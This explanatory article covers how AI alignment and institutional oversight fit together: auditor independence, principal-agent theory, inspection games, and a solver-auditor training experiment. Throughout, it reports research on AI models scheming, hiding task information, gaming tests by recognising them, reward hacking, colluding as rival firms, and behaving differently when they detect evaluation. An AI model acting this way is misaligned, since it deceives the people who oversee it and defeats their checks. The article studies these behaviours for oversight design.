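# Combining AI alignment with institutional oversight: incentives, accountability and the checking of auditors

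## Who oversees AI development, and what each party does

Alignment is the degree to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues what its developer or overseer intends, including when nobody is watching it. Researchers also use the word for the work of achieving this. Institutional oversight aims to make the people and organisations around the system do what the public needs. These include the company that trains the system, the outside groups that test it, and the officials who write and enforce the rules. The study of alignment developed mainly in computer science and the study of oversight in law, economics and accounting, but neither can achieve much alone. Any claim that a system is safe relies on a technical method and comes from an organisation, so a reader has reason to ask about both.

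A modern AI model is a large neural network, and its developer does not write its behaviour line by line. In much of the training, the developer sets the model tasks, scores the outputs and adjusts the network to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model can score well without achieving it. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair some software and judges the work by whether a set of automatic tests passes. The model may pass the tests by repairing the fault, but it may also pass them by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which leaves the software broken.

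OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists false claims of having finished a task among the most common failures in everyday use. The larger worry is scheming, in which a model acts as if aligned while it pursues something else. OpenAI compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so that he looks as law-abiding as an honest colleague and more successful. If the comparison is right, good results alone cannot settle whether a system is aligned, and somebody has to examine how it produced them.

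### The parties

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as a developer if it trains models from scratch or significantly extends an existing model's capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example. A developer sees more than anyone else, including the training data, saved copies of the model from each stage of training, activity logs and disagreements among its staff. It also decides the most, including what to train, when to release it and, in large part, who else can examine it. But it makes these decisions while competing on capability, speed and market position. The paper describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

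A deployer puts a model to use and sets its permissions, such as whether it may send messages, spend money or change files. OpenAI deploys its own models in ChatGPT, and Microsoft deploys OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistant. A deployer sees how the system behaves with its own customers and data, but it usually knows little about how the developer trained the model. So, according to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of the deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

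Evaluators test a model or its safeguards and report what they find. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. The developer decides what an evaluator can see and for how long. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business days. SecureBio could choose its tests and draw its own conclusions, but it had to reduce the scope of its evaluation, and OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. Some outsiders, whom the industry calls embedded evaluators, now work inside a developer with close to an employee's access.

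An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's claim is true or whether the company has met a standard. Apollo Research, a research organisation that also runs evaluations, set out to fill this role in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo is to judge whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the company's existing safeguards would detect this. It may see selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions. Apollo reaches its own conclusions but cannot make OpenAI act on them, which is why it argued that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them.

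The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests models before release, as does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. The British institute works by agreement with the companies. It can warn a developer or a minister, but it cannot order a company to hold a model back.

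A regulator makes or enforces binding rules, and it need not deal with models. Under a September 2026 law, California's Government Operations Agency will register everyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The agency will see auditors' certifications and operating procedures, and it will control who can enter the trade.

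Legal power and direct knowledge of the model tend to belong to different parties. The developer knows most about the model but has an interest in how it is judged, while the regulator can compel others but sees mainly what they file. Tests and audits are the two main ways of getting knowledge from the developer to the regulator, and people often confuse them.

### Test results and audit opinions

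In work OpenAI published in 2025, the company and Apollo Research measured how often models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted task-relevant information. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a written set of rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

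Those figures describe how two models behaved in a particular set of tests. They do not show that the models have stopped scheming, and OpenAI did not claim this. Rare but serious failures remained, and the company warned that models had become better at recognising tests, which may have distorted the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from test results about behaviour in other settings, though he does not think evaluations are worthless. He also said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing so to pursue a very long-term goal.

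An audit starts with a claim or a standard and then turns to the evidence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes general rules for auditing. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft of the edition published in May 2026, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering objective evidence and determining how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. The criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence with, such as a law, a contract or a company's own policy. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an external audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, because otherwise the people who rely on it cannot act.

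If a company claims that "our models rarely deceive us" and cites the 0.4% as evidence, an auditor would want to know whether the tests resembled the model's work in practice, whether the model could tell it was being tested, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. The auditor would also want to know whether the company ran other tests and left them out, and whether its monitoring would have caught the remaining failures. Published material seldom answers these questions. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely see the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They use *verification* for checking whether a specific claim is true, *evaluation* for measuring or analysing a system or company, and *assessment* for both. An audit may use either verification or evaluation, but it has to provide assurance that others can rely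 on.

Everyday usage is much looser. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen describes people using "auditing", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weak points) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for quite different activities. Her team looked at, by her estimate, hundreds of assessment efforts and placed them on two axes. One runs from open-ended exploration, where testers have no fixed list of harms to look for, to checking a single fact. The other runs from low to high independence.

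New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. These audits are fairly narrow because auditors compute a specific bias metric, which makes results comparable across organisations but is badly suited to finding a form of discrimination that nobody has thought of yet. A developer's own staff test a new model more broadly before release, and early enough to change the design, but they are less independent because they work for the company whose product they are criticising.

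### First-, second- and third-party audits

The usual terms for how independent an audit is come from business auditing. ISO calls an audit first-party when an organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier. Independent auditing organisations, such as certification bodies and government agencies, conduct third-party audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) applied these terms to AI: a company's ethics team can conduct a first-party audit, and a public authority conducts a second-party audit when it tests a facial recognition product for bias before buying it.

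Papers use different names for the arrangement that matters most in AI at present, in which a developer hires an outside group to examine it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls this a second-party audit and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also reserves "third party" for auditors the company has not hired, but calls the hired auditor "external".

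| Who does the audit | ISO | *Outsider Oversight* | *Addressing the regulatory gap* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party | First party | Internal |
| A customer, or a firm the customer hires | Second party | Second party | No separate term | No separate term |
| An outside group the developer hires | Third party if it certifies; first party if it acts on the developer's behalf | Third party, if independent | Second party | External |
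| A nonprofit with no contract with the developer | Third party, if an independent auditing organisation | Third-party oversight, but not usually an "audit" | Third party | Third party |

These definitions affect how to read AI companies' commitments. In September 2026 the heads of six large AI companies signed a White House document in which, NPR reported, they committed to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI fits that phrase, but it is also a second-party audit under one of the definitions above.

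A contract with the audited company may compromise an auditor's independence, but it is often how the auditor gets access. Bogen observes that outsiders with no tie to a company can speak freely but often lack the technical access to check whether their data are accurate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* recognizes that such outsiders can expose flaws in systems already on the market and force a response through publicity, but it does not count their work as the kind of audit it proposes, because that requires formal access. The label "third-party" is therefore of little use unless readers also know who hired the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could see.

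### The chain of delegation

To delegate is to leave a task to someone who will know more about how it is going than you do. The oversight of AI is a series of such steps:

public → regulator → auditor → developer → model → deployer

Members of the public cannot inspect a data centre, so they leave oversight to lawmakers and regulators. Regulators seldom have the staff to examine an advanced model, so they rely on auditors and evaluators, and a state institute provides technical advice within government. Auditors do not run the company, so they depend on the developer to open its records and fix the faults they find. The developer delegates work to a model whose aims it cannot observe directly. The deployer adds instructions and permissions but knows less about the model than the developer does.

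Outside audits of AI developers are largely voluntary. California's new laws do not require developers to commission them, according to Mondaq, and the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. The developer usually picks the auditor and grants it access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the registration law, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". In 2020, before any techniques for auditing AI systems had become established, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed third-party audits and said that government and civil society should hold the auditors to account.

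Institutional and technical checks need each other. A legal duty to build aligned systems has little force if nobody can test for alignment, and even an excellent test achieves little if the developer may skip it or hide the result. Oversight also has to account for the checkers' own aims. An auditor may want the next contract, a state institute may want to stay on good terms with industry, and an AI system that reads material for the auditor may have acquired aims that nobody intended.

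AI alignment and institutional oversight both became urgent in 2026, when AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites. The heads of leading companies then committed to outside evaluation, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that models were becoming so aware of their situation that developers were losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching. By November, a panel advising California's governor wanted the state to require independent testing and license the auditors, with the power to revoke the licence of any that lost their independence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

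## Alignment and oversight as problems of delegation

Economists call the party who hands over a task the principal and the party who takes it on the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principal and has different goals. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, and so does every party in the chain from the public to the deployer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the misspecified objectives of AI systems as another principal-agent problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that when AI agents have private information and misaligned goals, the situation is "structurally equivalent" to agency loss, the economists' term for what a principal loses by delegating.

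If alignment and oversight are both problems of delegation, a developer training a model and a regulator relying on an auditor face the same difficulty, and both can draw on decades of research into contracts. The comparison explains much of why oversight fails, but it is a less reliable source of remedies, because fines work only on auditors and retraining only on models.

### What a principal cannot see or write down

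Hidden action, also known as moral hazard, arises when the principal sees a result but not how the agent produced it. A developer sees that a program passes its tests, but may not see whether the model repaired the fault. A regulator sees a signed report, but not how many records the auditor opened. Hidden information arises when the agent knows something that the principal doesn't and that would change the principal's decision. Before bidding for the work, an audit firm knows how well its staff understand neural networks. A model may detect that it is being tested when its developer believes the test looks like real use.

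Contract theory fully solves one version of the delegation problem, in which the agent alone knows what a project will cost, does not mind risk and has enough money to buy the project. The principal can sell it to the agent for a lump sum. The agent then keeps all the returns, so it has a strong incentive to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, treat giving a machine the true human utility function as equivalent to this sale. They suggest that designers could move towards it by rewarding a system for the wider effects of its work. For example, a social network might score its photo-tagging system partly on advertising revenue and bad publicity, since an offensive tag would reduce revenue and generate bad publicity. This remedy would not work for auditors, because an auditor that owned the company it audits would know a great deal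 about it but would have a strong reason to keep bad news private.

The principal could instead try to write a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would align the two perfectly, but real contracts fall short of this even when they look complete. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

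Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare why contracts have gaps with why reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training, go wrong. People cannot think of every situation, and drafting contracts and engineering rewards both cost money. Some contract terms are useless because no court could verify them, and some rewards are useless because nobody knows how to train a system on them. Sometimes the parties to a contract leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate, much as a developer expects to revise a reward after seeing what it produces. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. On this view, such misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point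 to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

An auditor's contract has the same weakness. A developer might hire an evaluator to measure what a model knows about biology, and the contract might not specify what to do if the model tampers with the activity log during the test.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

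A contract can also do harm through what it includes. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard analysis in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

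In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (task 1) and into higher-order thinking (task 2). The school can measure only the first, and only with some error. It pays a salary plus a bonus α for each unit of measured performance. The teacher weighs the pay against the personal cost of effort, C, and dislikes uncertain income. When the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus for the school is:

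α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ² (C₁₁ − (C₁₂)²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on each task. The subscripts on C mark second derivatives, which describe how effort on one task changes the cost of further effort on that task or the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. The numerator is therefore the gain from more tested work minus the loss from less untested work. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the test is noisy (σ²) or the teacher is averse to risk (r).

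Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth $10 to the school and an extra hour on thinking skills is worth $12, and ignore risk. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills, the best bonus is $10 − $6, or $4. If it displaces a full hour, the same calculation gives −$2. A penalty for good results would lead teachers to produce bad ones on purpose, so the school does best with a flat salary.

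Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder whose punctuality is measurable and whose attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, which competes with punctuality for the same hours, then any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put all their effort into that. A fixed price is therefore best, even if the builder does not mind risk. The proof also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the principal asks.

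In AI training, the multitask model's bonus corresponds to how hard training pushes on the score, and its effort corresponds to the behaviour that training strengthens. When a grader counts passed tests, passing them is the measured task and leaving the user with working software is the unmeasured one. Training that pushes harder on the score will strengthen whatever behaviour raises it most easily. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from the multitask model that a designer should sometimes reward a measurable goal less than is feasible. For example, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed, because a strong one would outweigh the much less reliable reward for accommodating other drivers.

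The flat salary does not carry over to AI training, though. A teacher on a flat salary still teaches, but a training algorithm cannot improve a model if every output gets the same score. The developer therefore has to keep some reward, and can only weaken it or find ways to measure more of the job.

The evaluator is closer to the teacher. Suppose a regulator pays an evaluator for each test completed. A standard test that takes an hour then earns as much as a week spent following up one odd result. An evaluator with few staff will run the standard tests, and its report will look thorough. A fixed fee removes that incentive, and the assumption about unpaid effort is plausible for people who chose this work because they care about it. But a fixed fee also pays the same for a careless search as for a careful one. Game theorists study this problem as a contest between a solver who may cut corners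 and an auditor who must spend resources to check.

Another solution, from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is to put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. A regulator could pay one team by volume for standard tests and give a different team a fixed budget to look for failures that nobody has listed. In their model, it can also help to limit an agent's competing activities when its main work is hard to measure. For an evaluator, this might mean limiting the other services it sells.

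The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers both neglect and tampering. A teacher who drills pupils for the test neglects the work that the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a case of tampering in Greenville, South Carolina, where a teacher gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test so that her own rating would improve. A model that writes code to recognise its tests is tampering in much the same way. Measuring more of the job can reduce neglect, but it does little against tampering unless the new measure is harder for the agent to tamper with than the old one.

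### Filling the gaps with norms

Gaps in contracts between people do less damage than one might expect from the theory. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not mention vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because a worker who broke it would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or a good reputation, or at least feel ashamed. Courts, employers and customs in effect add an unwritten term to the contract.

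Their central conjecture is that any robust solution to alignment will need this kind of outside support. The system would have to learn to predict what the people around it would judge wrongful, and count that as a loss. They think giving it a fixed list of norms instead is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but people may care very much if the vase is sacred to those patients.

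The evaluator whose contract does not cover tampered logs relies on the same support. An experienced evaluator would probably report the tampering anyway, out of professional duty or concern for its reputation. This support is weaker where a profession's norms are less settled, and the people who assess AI systems do not yet agree on what counts as an audit.

### Institutions around the model and inside it

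In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can rely on norms inside a model at all. They argue that capable models can acquire goals their developers never specified, and may override the constraints they learned in training when those constraints get in the way. They also argue that agents that each seem aligned in isolation can end up colluding when they interact.

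The premises are not equally well supported. Small-scale experiments have clearly shown that models can acquire unintended goals. In a game called CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It is harder to establish that models will override their constraints to pursue lasting goals of their own. Pierucci and colleagues cite tests in which models deceived their overseers, but they also cite a review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking. Alex Mallen likewise judges that current systems do not game tasks for the sake of very long-term goals.

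Their answer is to leave the agent's goals alone and change what it gains from acting on them. If uᵢ(a) is what agent i gets from a set of actions a, the institution subtracts a sanction:

new payoff = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a)

When S exceeds the most any agent could gain by breaking the rules, no agent acting alone profits from breaking them. This requires monitoring to notice violations, adjudication to decide whether one occurred and enforcement to impose the penalty. A published "governance graph" lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another.

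The formula has no term for the chance of getting caught. In a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) add one by requiring that pS be at least as large as the gain from collusion, where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty and S is the size of that penalty. If the gain is 100 and the monitor catches one case in four, the penalty must be at least 400. Weaker monitoring therefore requires a larger penalty, and no penalty is large enough if there is no monitoring.

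They also ran an experiment in which pairs of AI models played rival firms that repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, and could raise their profits by dividing the market between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any governance and 5.6% of runs with monitoring, fines and suspensions (90 runs per condition). A written ban on collusion in the models' instructions produced no reliable improvement.

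This is good evidence that a written rule can fail where an enforced one works, but weaker evidence about agents with hidden goals. The experimenters had set the models to maximise profit and therefore knew what a fine would take away. The governed firms also received a notice every round about their standing and the penalties, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

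*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) states that an incentive counts only if it enters the agent's decision. In 240 runs with two models, framing a task in terms of incentives had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources on the hardest group of tasks raised success from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost, but that gain may show only that more computing helps. The experiment is small and does not rule out an effect of framing, but it gives some reason to doubt that threats and promises in a prompt work as wages do.

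Chai proposes building institutions into the model itself. He compares current training, in which people or other models judge outputs and correct them, to a city with no property rights or traffic laws, where a policeman has to watch every transaction. He thinks this correction does not change the model's internal organisation, and that it becomes less adequate as systems take thousands of steps that nobody reviews. Institutions, he argues, should instead make good behaviour the easiest option.

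In Chai's design, a system consists of five modules that compete for computing resources: exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. Suppose the exploration module produces a plausible but false answer. The knowledge module detects a conflict with its stored facts, the rules module detects an inconsistency, and both penalize the modules responsible. Those modules get fewer resources in later rounds, so fabrication leaves them worse off than honest work would. People still decide which modules exist, set the initial rules between them and watch for drift.

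The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its design depends on the knowledge module having the right facts and on penalties reaching the module that caused the harm. Meeting those conditions is the hard part of the original problem. Chai concedes that the modules might settle on bland answers that avoid every penalty, and that the design cannot determine which values to build in. He replies that no institution is perfect, and that a good one penalizes misalignment and makes it detectable and correctable under permanent human oversight.

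### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer has more ways to test and change a model than a regulator has with an audit firm. It can copy the model and run it a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one detail each time. For example, it could ask the model to assess the same company under two names and see whether the verdict changes. Nobody can rerun an audit firm's year with a different client, and the firm remembers its last engagement. The developer can also examine the model's internal activity, though it may not be able to interpret what it finds, and can retrain the model if it dislikes the results. These powers reduce the problem of hidden action, but they do not remove it if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

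A fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence can deter an audit firm. A model has no money, so a fine for its conduct falls on the company that owns or deploys it and deters that company rather than the model. This may still be useful, because the company can retrain the model.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may lack the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that keep many people honest without a penalty. They argue that this strengthens the case for formal sanctions, since nothing else is available. But a sanction deters an agent only if it affects something the agent values. To set the sanction S above the gain from breaking a rule, the designer has to know what the agent gains, and Pierucci and colleagues start from the premise that developers may not know what the agent is pursuing. Suspension is therefore more dependable than a fine, because an agent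 with no access to the market cannot collude there, whatever its goals.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also defend their comparison against a more basic objection, that a machine would seem to need no incentive to cooperate because its designer chooses its goal, whereas human agents have interests of their own. They reply that the system acts on the reward it received, not the one its designer had in mind. Any difference between the two creates a conflict of interest, even in a simple system with no plan to deceive anyone. They admit that outside penalties seem difficult to apply to an AI, but note that people also internalise penalties as guilt and shame. Designers could build in a counterpart, they suggest, by training a system to assign a loss to actions it predicts others would condemn.

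Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want norms to work inside the agent, whereas Pierucci and colleagues expect a capable agent to override norms held internally. An internal norm has to come from training, which is subject to the same gaps as any other reward. An external sanction has to affect something that the agent's choices depend on. Overseers of audit firms can use professional norms and penalties together, because people respond to both.

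### A warning that passes through four hands

Most of these models have one principal and one agent. AI oversight has several such pairs in a chain, and small failures add up. Suppose a tester at an evaluation firm sees a model do something dangerous. The tester tells the firm's director, who tells the developer's safety team, which tells the company's executives, who tell the regulator. If each of the four passes on a serious warning with probability 0.9, the regulator hears about only 66% of such warnings (0.9⁴), even though each step is fairly reliable.

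The 0.9 is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.8 the warning arrives only 41% of the time. The calculation also assumes that somebody noticed the danger, that the message keeps its meaning and that the four links fail independently. The independence assumption has a limited effect, because with each link at 0.9 the result must lie between 60%, if no two links ever fail together, and 90%, if all four always do.

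The assumption that the warning has only one route matters more. If the director also writes directly to the regulator, again with probability 0.9, the chance that the warning arrives rises to about 88%. That figure assumes the director's two messages are independent, but a director who wants the developer's next contract might tell the developer and not the regulator. In Jean Tirole's model of collusion, an overseer can profit by hiding what it has found, so the probability at each link depends on the gain from staying silent.

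## What gives an auditor a reason to look

An auditor has to look for problems before it can report or hide them. Looking takes time and money, and an auditor that expects to find nothing has little reason to look. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which one party may break a rule and another may spend resources checking. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed one in 1962 to study arms control agreements. Economists later built similar games for tax audits, and researchers have applied them to AI companies and to the training of language models.

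### Fines, wages and bounties

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. He wrote the expected value of an offence as:

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Y is the offender's gain, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U measures how much the offender values the result. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. To someone indifferent to risk, the offence is worth Y − pf, so pf must exceed Y to deter it. This is essentially the condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues place on penalties for colluding AI agents.

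Policing also costs money, so Becker asked how many offences a society should put up with. In his model, the government sets the chance of conviction much as it sets the fine, and the police don't have to be persuaded to investigate.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes, among other things, monitoring enforcers and paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that those caught taking bribes lose a good job. If a company offers an inspector $50,000 for a clean report, and the bribe has a one in four chance of being discovered, the job has to be worth at least $200,000 more than the inspector's next best option. The government can recover some of this by charging inspectors a fee when they join. High pay deters bribery, but it does little about an inspector who takes no bribes and doesn't look very hard, unless the monitoring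 also detects careless inspections.

Becker and Stigler's other proposal is to pay enforcers for results. A private enforcer who proves a case collects the offender's fine, and one who fails covers the defendant's legal costs. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to Becker and Stigler, argues that private enforcement is clearly better than public enforcement in fewer cases than they believed. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* points out that enforcers paid for each detection can foresee that strong deterrence will cut their income, so they may monitor less closely than the government would like. They may also frame innocent people to collect the fee.

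### The game between a solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the offender's and enforcer's problems in one model and applies it to AI training. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to have the answer checked. Cheating includes giving a persuasive but wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty, and it requires no conscious motive. In the paper, an AI model has an "incentive" to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely.

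The solver receives one reward if its answer passes an audit or escapes one, and a lower reward if an audit exposes it. The difference between the two is the penalty gap. Cheating also brings a gain of its own, because ordinary training can favour answers that merely sound right. If the auditor checks a fraction q of answers, then:

solver's advantage from complying = q × penalty gap − gain from cheating

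The auditor earns a reward for each cheat it catches and pays a cost for every audit. When it audits an answer that turns out to be fine, it also pays a false-alarm cost. If the solver complies a fraction c of the time, then:

auditor's payoff per audit = (1 − c) × catch reward − c × false-alarm cost − audit cost

Suppose the catch reward is 10, the audit cost 2 and the false-alarm cost 6, while the gain from cheating is 1 and the penalty gap 5. Setting the solver's reward for a passing answer at zero gives these payoffs:

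| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver complies | Solver 0, auditor −8 | Solver 0, auditor 0 |
| Solver cheats | Solver −4, auditor 8 | Solver 1, auditor 0 |

None of the four combinations of fixed choices is a pure equilibrium, meaning one that neither side would want to change. If the solver cheats and nobody checks, the auditor can earn 8 by checking. Once the auditor checks, the solver does better by complying. The auditor then loses 8 each time it checks, so it stops checking, and the solver does better by cheating again.

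The game has no stable pair of fixed choices whenever the penalty gap exceeds a positive gain from cheating, a catch is worth more than an audit costs, and auditing honest work loses money. Outside those conditions, it does have one. For example, if a catch is worth less than the audit costs, the auditor never checks and the solver always cheats.

There is still a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its behaviour just enough to leave the other indifferent. The auditor is indifferent when its payoff per audit is zero, and the solver when its advantage from complying is zero. Solving the two equations gives:

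compliance = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

audit rate = gain from cheating / penalty gap

In the example, compliance is (10 − 2)/(10 + 6), or 50%, and the audit rate is 1/5, or 20%.

The solver's penalty does not appear in the formula for compliance. The last column below gives the share of all answers that are unaudited cheats.

| Change to the example | Compliance | Audit rate | Undetected cheating |
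|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 10 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Catch reward raised to 30 | 78% | 20% | 18% |

Doubling the penalty halves the auditing and leaves compliance unchanged, so slightly more cheating goes unnoticed. The harsher penalty at first deters cheating, but the auditor then finds less and checks less, until cheating is as attractive as before. If the audit rate stayed the same, as in Becker's model, the solver would comply more. Tripling the catch reward does raise compliance, because the auditor now finds it worthwhile to search through more honest work for each cheat. The returns diminish quickly, with 90% compliance requiring a catch reward of 74 and 99% requiring 794.

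Political scientists knew the result about penalties long before anyone applied it to AI, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim it as new. The laboratory experiments with people that they cite support only half of it. Higher punishments reduced inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the equilibrium predicts. They also cite a variant of the game in which rewarding the police increases crime. So the formulas are a reason to examine the auditor's pay as carefully as the offender's penalty, but they can't be used to set the amount of either.

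### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues do not expect two models in training to settle at the mixed equilibrium. Suppose compliance drifts from 50% to 55%. Auditing is no longer worthwhile, so the audit rate falls. Cheating then becomes the better strategy, and compliance drops below 50%, which makes auditing worthwhile again. Studies of learning in games have found that this kind of process can cycle indefinitely. There may also be no setting of the two networks that produces the required mixture on every question.

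The designer wants a solver that complies and an auditor that rarely has to check, because checking takes a lot of work when no automatic test can settle whether an answer is right. Under fixed rewards, this outcome is not an equilibrium, since a solver that nobody checks gains by cheating. But models change gradually, through many small updates, so continually adjusting the rewards may keep the two models close to the outcome the designer wants.

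The experiment tested this on programming problems. The solver and the auditor both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model trained to write code. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw the problem and the program, and either abstained or wrote a single test that should fail if the program had a bug. A separate set of tests established whether the program was correct.

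The researchers gave each outcome a value. A correct program that the auditor left alone was worth 1, and a wrong program that it caught was worth 0.5. An abstention by the solver was worth 0.1, a false alarm −0.3, and a wrong program that the auditor missed −1. These values reflected the designer's preferences, and the models did not train on them directly.

Training used eight reward profiles. One, for example, gave the auditor a larger reward for catches, and another penalised false alarms more heavily. In each of 80 rounds, an automatic controller picked a profile, the solver trained for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75, and the controller scored the pair on problems set aside for scoring. It chose the next profile by Thompson sampling, which favours options with good results so far but keeps trying those whose results are still uncertain.

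Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three baselines. Two trained both models under fixed rewards, and the third trained only the solver for the same total number of steps. They measured the hallucination rate, which here means wrong programs as a share of all responses, including abstentions.

| Training method | Hallucination rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
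| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The adaptive method reduced hallucinations by 52% compared with the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, its hallucination rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% rate for the fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

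Much of the improvement came from answering less often. A model can eliminate its hallucinations by never attempting a problem, and in a side experiment, a solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining came close to this, abstaining 97.5% of the time. The adaptive solver was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, it got 86% of them wrong, compared with 58% across all the problems. On LiveCodeBench, though, it solved fewer problems overall than the model with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, and by the designer's own values it did worse than the model before any of this training.

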